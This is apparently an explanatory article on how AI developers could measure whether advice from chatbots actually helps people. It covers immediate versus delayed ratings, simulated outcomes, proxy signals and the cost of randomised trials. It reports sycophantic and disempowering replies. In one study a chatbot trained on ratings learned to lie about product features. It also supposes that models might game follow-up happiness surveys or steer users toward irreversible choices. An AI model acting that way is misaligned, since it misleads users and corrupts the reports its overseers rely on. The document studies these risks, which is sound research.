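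The result doesn't show that people acted on bad advice either. Ibrahim and colleagues think friends and family seemed less satisfying next to an AI that always understood. That could happen even if all the AI's advice was good.

More careful questions might improve immediate ratings a little. When another 500 people tried all three versions, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose another version to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. A developer could therefore ask about the advice rather than which conversation people want to continue. This would not solve the problem, because Cheng and colleagues' participants also rated the agreeable AI higher for quality.

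### Ratings of real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, studied conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI system, for their own reasons. They used a language model to flag conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that the AI might distort the user's beliefs, make her moral judgements for her, or lead her to act against her own values. For example, some users had Claude write every message they sent to a romantic interest.

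Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some kind.

To study ratings, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions in which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up to the flagged conversations more often than average. In the much smaller number where the harm seemed to have happened, ratings varied with the kind of harm. Users who appeared to have acted on Claude's words, for instance by sending a message it had drafted, and regretted it gave a thumbs up much less often than average, while users who appeared to have adopted a false belief gave one more often than average.

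The comparison doesn't establish that people rate advice accurately once they have seen how it turns out, because it is partly circular. The researchers identified regretted actions largely from what users wrote, and someone who has just told Claude that it made her do something stupid is unlikely to click thumbs up. The group also excludes users who regretted a message but never came back to say so, and users whose message saved a friendship.

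The study includes later outcomes only when users mentioned them in the same conversation. For privacy reasons, the researchers didn't follow users from one conversation to the next. They also couldn't tell whether a different reply would have led to a better result.

Users' approval of disempowering replies also doesn't automatically make a model produce more of them. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such replies, generated up to 32 replies to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, to select the best. If the preference model favoured disempowering replies, as users appear to, these should have been selected more often as the number of replies to choose from grew. Their frequency didn't change much, so selecting replies with this preference model apparently didn't make the problem worse, but it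 didn't correct it either.

### Asking again after people have acted

The simplest alternative is for the developer to record the advice, wait a few weeks or months so the user has time to act, and then ask her what she did and how it turned out. This takes little more work than collecting an immediate rating, and her answers draw on information nobody had when the conversation ended.

An experiment in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much that information can matter. Two hundred people shopped in an imaginary store with the help of one of two chatbots. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products' features only from the chatbot. Shoppers rated the chatbot after deciding what, if anything, to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

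| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on buyers returning the product | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings gave no sign that one chatbot was much worse than the other, while the second ratings made it obvious.

Personal decisions are much harder to judge afterwards than the purchase of a television, whose resolution the buyer can check. A man who has left his wife can't check how the marriage would have gone. In Levitt's study, participants' belief that they had chosen correctly hardly predicted their later happiness, and nearly all the women in the Turnaway Study came to accept whichever outcome they had. Another problem is that people who have adopted a false belief may still be grateful to the AI a year later.

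Random assignment would help with some of this. If a developer assigns users at random to one of two models and people tend to endorse whatever happened, both models' delayed ratings will be too high, but the better model may still score higher. The comparison can still go wrong if different kinds of users answer the follow-up for each model. Suppose advice from model A turns out well for 60% of users, and advice from model B for 50%. With both models, 40% of the satisfied users reply. Among the dissatisfied, 20% of A's users reply but only 10% of B's, perhaps because more of B's were annoyed enough to close their accounts. Then 75% of the replies about A will be favourable, compared with 80% of those about B, so the worse model will score higher.

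### Simulating what happens next

Delayed ratings also arrive too slowly for most training, so Liang and colleagues suggest simulating what happens after the advice. In their method, a chatbot advises a user played by a language model, and the user makes a decision. Another language model predicts the result. A simulated evaluator compares two such conversations, along with their predicted outcomes, and picks the better conversation. The developer trains the chatbot on those judgements.

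The method is meant to stop a chatbot from getting a good rating by making the user too optimistic. Suppose a shopper values a television at +1 if it has 8K resolution and at −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. The television doesn't have it, but the chatbot says that it does, and she becomes 90% sure. Straight after the conversation, the purchase looks to her to be worth

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

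If the chatbot had answered honestly, she would have bought nothing, for a value of 0, so the lie gets the better immediate rating. Suppose the rating instead depends on a simulation that doesn't use the chatbot's answer and gives the television a 10% chance of having 8K. The purchase is then worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and honesty gets the better rating. Liang and colleagues point out that the simulation needn't be perfect. If it wrongly put the chance at 40%, the purchase would still be worth −0.2, and exaggerating would not raise that figure.

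In the main shopping test, training on immediate ratings made simulated users steadily more satisfied while the value of their purchases fell below zero. Training on simulated outcomes improved both. It had a much smaller effect on sycophancy in an unrelated test, lowering the rate from 68.5% before training to 66.7%, while training on immediate ratings raised it to 70.0%.

The method probably wouldn't work as well for personal advice. If the simulation had given the television a 60% chance of having 8K, the purchase would have had an estimated value of 0.2, and training would have rewarded the lie. For shopping, the researchers could prevent such errors with a table of each product's true features, but no table lists what happens when someone tells her father that she isn't coming home for Christmas. If a language model overestimated how well such conversations go, it would reward advice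 to have them, and training would make the adviser reproduce the same error.

The theory also assumes that what the user wants stays the same, but advice about a career or a marriage can change it. If an AI persuades an ambitious woman that ambition is unhealthy, the evaluator has to decide whether to judge the outcome by her old values or her new ones, and a better simulation would not settle that.

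Developers could at least check the simulation against real studies. For example, they could use it to predict how happy Levitt's participants were six months after heads and after tails, using only what participants said before the toss. A simulation that couldn't reproduce differences between groups in past experiments would be a poor basis for training an adviser.

### Using an early sign in place of a late result

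A developer could instead look for an early sign, measurable within days or weeks, that reliably predicts the much later outcome. The developer would first run several long trials and measure both the early sign and the later outcome in each. If the advice that most improved the early sign also most improved the later outcome, the developer could use the early sign alone in future trials. This could save years. It could also make trials much smaller, as counting interviews instead of jobs did for the Edinburgh job-search study.

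But early results can predict who does well later without showing the effect of the advice. In Levitt's coin-toss study, participants who were happy at two months tended to be happy at six months too, but the effect of getting heads on an important question was clear only at six months.

In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, the sycophantic AI made people feel more understood but no more humble about their own opinions, and they became less satisfied with their social lives. When other people make someone feel understood, she tends to do better in other ways, including being more humble about her opinions. The study gives developers a reason not to assume that feeling understood is also an early sign that an AI adviser is doing people good.

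Even a well-tested early sign may stop predicting later outcomes once developers train models on it. Suppose earlier trials show that lonely users who phone a friend within a week are happier a year later. If a developer rewards a model for every phone call, the model may pester people into short, awkward calls. The developer would have to repeat the year-long trials from time to time, especially after a major change to the model.

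### What a trial of whole systems would cost

A randomised trial measures the effect of advice more directly than any of these methods. A developer would randomly assign people to one AI system or another and compare how they were doing months later. The difference between the groups is the intention-to-treat effect, which includes all the effects of the advice, whether or not people followed it. The main drawback is that a trial needs many people.

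Levitt's coin toss gives a rough idea of that number. Opposite recommendations changed 11.2% of important choices. If each changed choice is worth half a standard deviation of happiness, the average effect on everyone is

0.112 × 0.5 = 0.056 standard deviations

For an effect of d standard deviations, the usual formula for the number of people in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

A result must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. Adding 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of such a result if the effect is real. With d = 0.056, the formula gives 15.68 / 0.003136, or 5,000 people in each group.

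That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. Levitt's own estimate of the value of a changed choice was larger but very uncertain, at 2.15 points, or about 0.86 standard deviations. The coin also gave the two groups opposite advice, while two modern AI systems would often agree. The last row below shows the result if they give opposite advice to only a quarter of users and the same advice to everyone else.

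| Choices that differ between the groups | Value of a changed choice, in standard deviations | Average effect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2% | 0.86 | 0.096 | 1,700 |
| 11.2% | 0.5 | 0.056 | 5,000 |
| 2.8% | 0.5 | 0.014 | 80,000 |

Akbulut and colleagues planned their five-day trial to detect effects of 0.30 standard deviations, for which 380 people per group was more than enough. They ended up with about 330 per group. In a trial of that size, an effect of 0.056 standard deviations would be smaller than the standard error of about 0.08.

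Measuring people's happiness before the advice reduces the number of people a trial needs, because it accounts for some of the differences between them that the advice didn't cause. If the earlier and later answers correlate at r, the trial needs 1 − r² times as many people. With a correlation of 0.47, as between Levitt's two surveys, 5,000 falls to about 3,900. With a correlation of 0.9, as for the British trial's long questionnaire, it falls to 950, although answers six months apart are unlikely to correlate that strongly. But if 40% of people don't answer the final survey, the developer has to recruit about 8,300 people to get 5,000 answers.

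A company with millions of users could run a trial of this size to choose between two systems, or to compare two policies for the same system, such as recommending a change to undecided people or first asking what they would lose by changing. The company might replace the model before the result arrives, as happened with the version of GPT-4o in the British trial. A finding about a policy may stay useful for longer, though the company would need to check it on the new model.

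Developers can't realistically score single replies this way. They can't tell from one user's happiness six months later what effect a reply had, especially when the conversation contained dozens of replies. To compare just two replies, a developer would have to give each to thousands of people with much the same problem. Liang and colleagues trained their chatbots on 10,000 comparisons for each kind of advice. At 5,000 people per reply, measuring real outcomes for that many comparisons would take 100 million people.

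A trial that compares whole systems avoids this difficulty because researchers don't need to know which reply helped whom. Chance events in 5,000 people's lives largely cancel out in the average. But the average gives a developer very little to train on, because it shows which system did better but not what to change in the other.

### The limits of experimenting with advice

Researchers who study AI advice usually protect people by keeping the stakes low. Cheng and colleagues asked about fairly minor conflicts that were already over, and afterwards told everyone which version of the AI they had talked to. Akbulut and colleagues had an ethics board review their study and let participants have their data deleted at the end. In a pilot with 119 people, they noticed the model making some conversations more emotional and changed its instructions before the main trial.

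These protections work less well for the decisions that matter most. Telling someone that an AI was under instructions to agree with her may undo the effect of a 20-minute conversation, but not a resignation or a divorce. People who never agreed to take part, such as the partner she leaves, can also get hurt.

Ibrahim and colleagues went further than most by giving some people three weeks of uncritical support on questionable choices they were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. They chose these topics because uncritical support could do real damage there. A Stanford ethics board approved the study, and commercial chatbots often already respond in much the same way. But the same design would be hard to defend if the topic were whether to stop taking a prescribed medicine.

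Random assignment is easiest to justify when informed people disagree about which advice is better and nobody gets advice that the researchers think is worse. A trial could meet that standard by comparing two systems that a developer would be willing to release anyway, among people who have agreed to take part. It would still need a way to stop early if one group started doing badly, and it should send anyone in danger in either group straight to help.

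Following up with people also raises a privacy problem. To connect advice with its results, someone has to record who asked for it and contact them months later. If a woman asked about leaving her violent husband, a follow-up email that he reads could put her in danger.

### When the adviser can influence the report

If a developer solved all these problems and rewarded a model for how happy its users say they are six months later, training would favour anything that raises those answers, whether or not it improves anyone's life. Liang and colleagues' experiments show how this can happen with immediate ratings. Their chatbot came to claim that televisions had features they lacked, although nobody had set out to train it to lie.

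A model that stays in touch with its users would have many more opportunities to raise their survey answers. It could send a cheerful message the day before the survey, or keep reminding people of the good side of whatever they had chosen. If such messages raised everyone's answers by 0.1 standard deviations, the model would receive nearly twice as much reward as the 0.056 from advice that improved some people's lives. Sending them would also be much easier to learn, because they would work on almost everyone.

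Rewarding advice that people endorse in hindsight could be worse. People may be more willing to accept a decision once they can't reverse it, and if so, training would favour advice to make irreversible decisions. For example, a model might steer an undecided couple towards having a baby because few parents later say they regret having their child.

No study has yet trained a model on people's real happiness months later, so nobody knows how serious this would be. Developers can make it less likely by using results that the adviser can't easily influence, such as employment records or reports from friends like those Levitt collected. They can also have someone else run the survey and prevent the model from mentioning it. These safeguards can still fail, because a user who has accepted the model's account of her life may persuade her friends of it too.

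A stronger precaution is to keep the follow-up results out of training and use them only to choose between finished models. The models would then have far less opportunity to adapt to the survey. But if a company always released the model that scored best, it would still select for the same tricks after enough rounds, though more slowly.
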